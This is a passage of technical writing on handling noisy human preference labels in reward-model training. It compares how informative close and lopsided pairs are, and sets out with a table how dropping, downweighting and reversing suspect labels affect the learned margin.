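Truly close pairs also differ in how informative their labels are. Suppose that reward is the sum of accuracy and polish. In one pair, response A is 0.1 more accurate than B and otherwise identical. In another, A is 3 points more accurate and B is 3 points more polished. The reward gap is close to zero in both pairs. But a label's information about the weight of accuracy grows with the square of the difference in accuracy, so a label on the second pair is about 900 times as informative about that weight. Votes on pairs like the second are the main evidence of how raters trade one quality against another, even though each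 vote is nearly random.

Very lopsided pairs also provide little information. If two responses differ in a single quality, the information an unflipped vote gives about that quality's weight is proportional to $m^2\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the gap. The information peaks at a gap of 2.4, or about 1.7 with 20% flips. This may be why Wang and colleagues' top tenth was not their best, and why a threshold of 0.99, which keeps only gaps above 4.6, hurt in Gao, Alon and Metzler's test.

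### Dropping, downweighting and reversing

After finding a suspect label, a developer still has to decide what to do with it. The table compares how strongly the label pulls on the margin under four treatments, at a flip rate of 20%. A minus sign means a pull against the label. Downweighting here uses the mixture likelihood, which is the correct treatment if flips are random, their rate is known and the margin is accurate:

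| Treatment | Label contradicted at margin 1 | Label contradicted at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Downweight | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse | −0.27 | −0.05 |

Dropping the label comes closest to the correct pull at a margin of 3, while dropping and keeping it are almost equally wrong at a margin of 1. Reversing the label is the worst of the four options at a margin of 1 and is still worse than dropping it at a margin of 3.

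Like small-loss selection, dropping contradicted labels can also exaggerate reward gaps. For a pair with many votes, a true gap of 1 and 20% of labels flipped, training on all the votes gives a gap of 0.57. If a filter removes every contradicted label, no votes for the worse response remain and the margin can grow without limit. Removing a random 35% of the contradicted labels would restore the true gap, but at a true gap of 3, it would take removing 83%. A filter with a fixed threshold removes either all or none of the contradicted labels at a given margin, so it overstates some gaps and leaves others compressed. Downweighting avoids this, but it needs a flip rate and margins on the right scale.

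Reversing labels makes more sense when the developer cares about the gold order but not the size of the gaps, for example when each question has a correct answer. It also suits errors with a known mechanical cause, such as a script that swapped two columns in one batch. Otherwise, results are mixed. Reversal helped on HH-RLHF dialogues in *RLTHF*, gained less than a point in Gao, Li and colleagues' comparison, and did not help on their hardest 40%.

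A filter that runs once also makes its mistakes permanent. ROPO instead updates which fifth of the pairs it drops as the model learns, so a difficult but correctly labeled pair can return once the model ranks it properly. Before filtering, a developer can have careful raters relabel a hundred of the pairs that would be removed, to estimate the share of wrong labels among such pairs to within about five percentage points. If that share is well below one half, most of the pairs are hard or close, and the filter is discarding genuine judgments.
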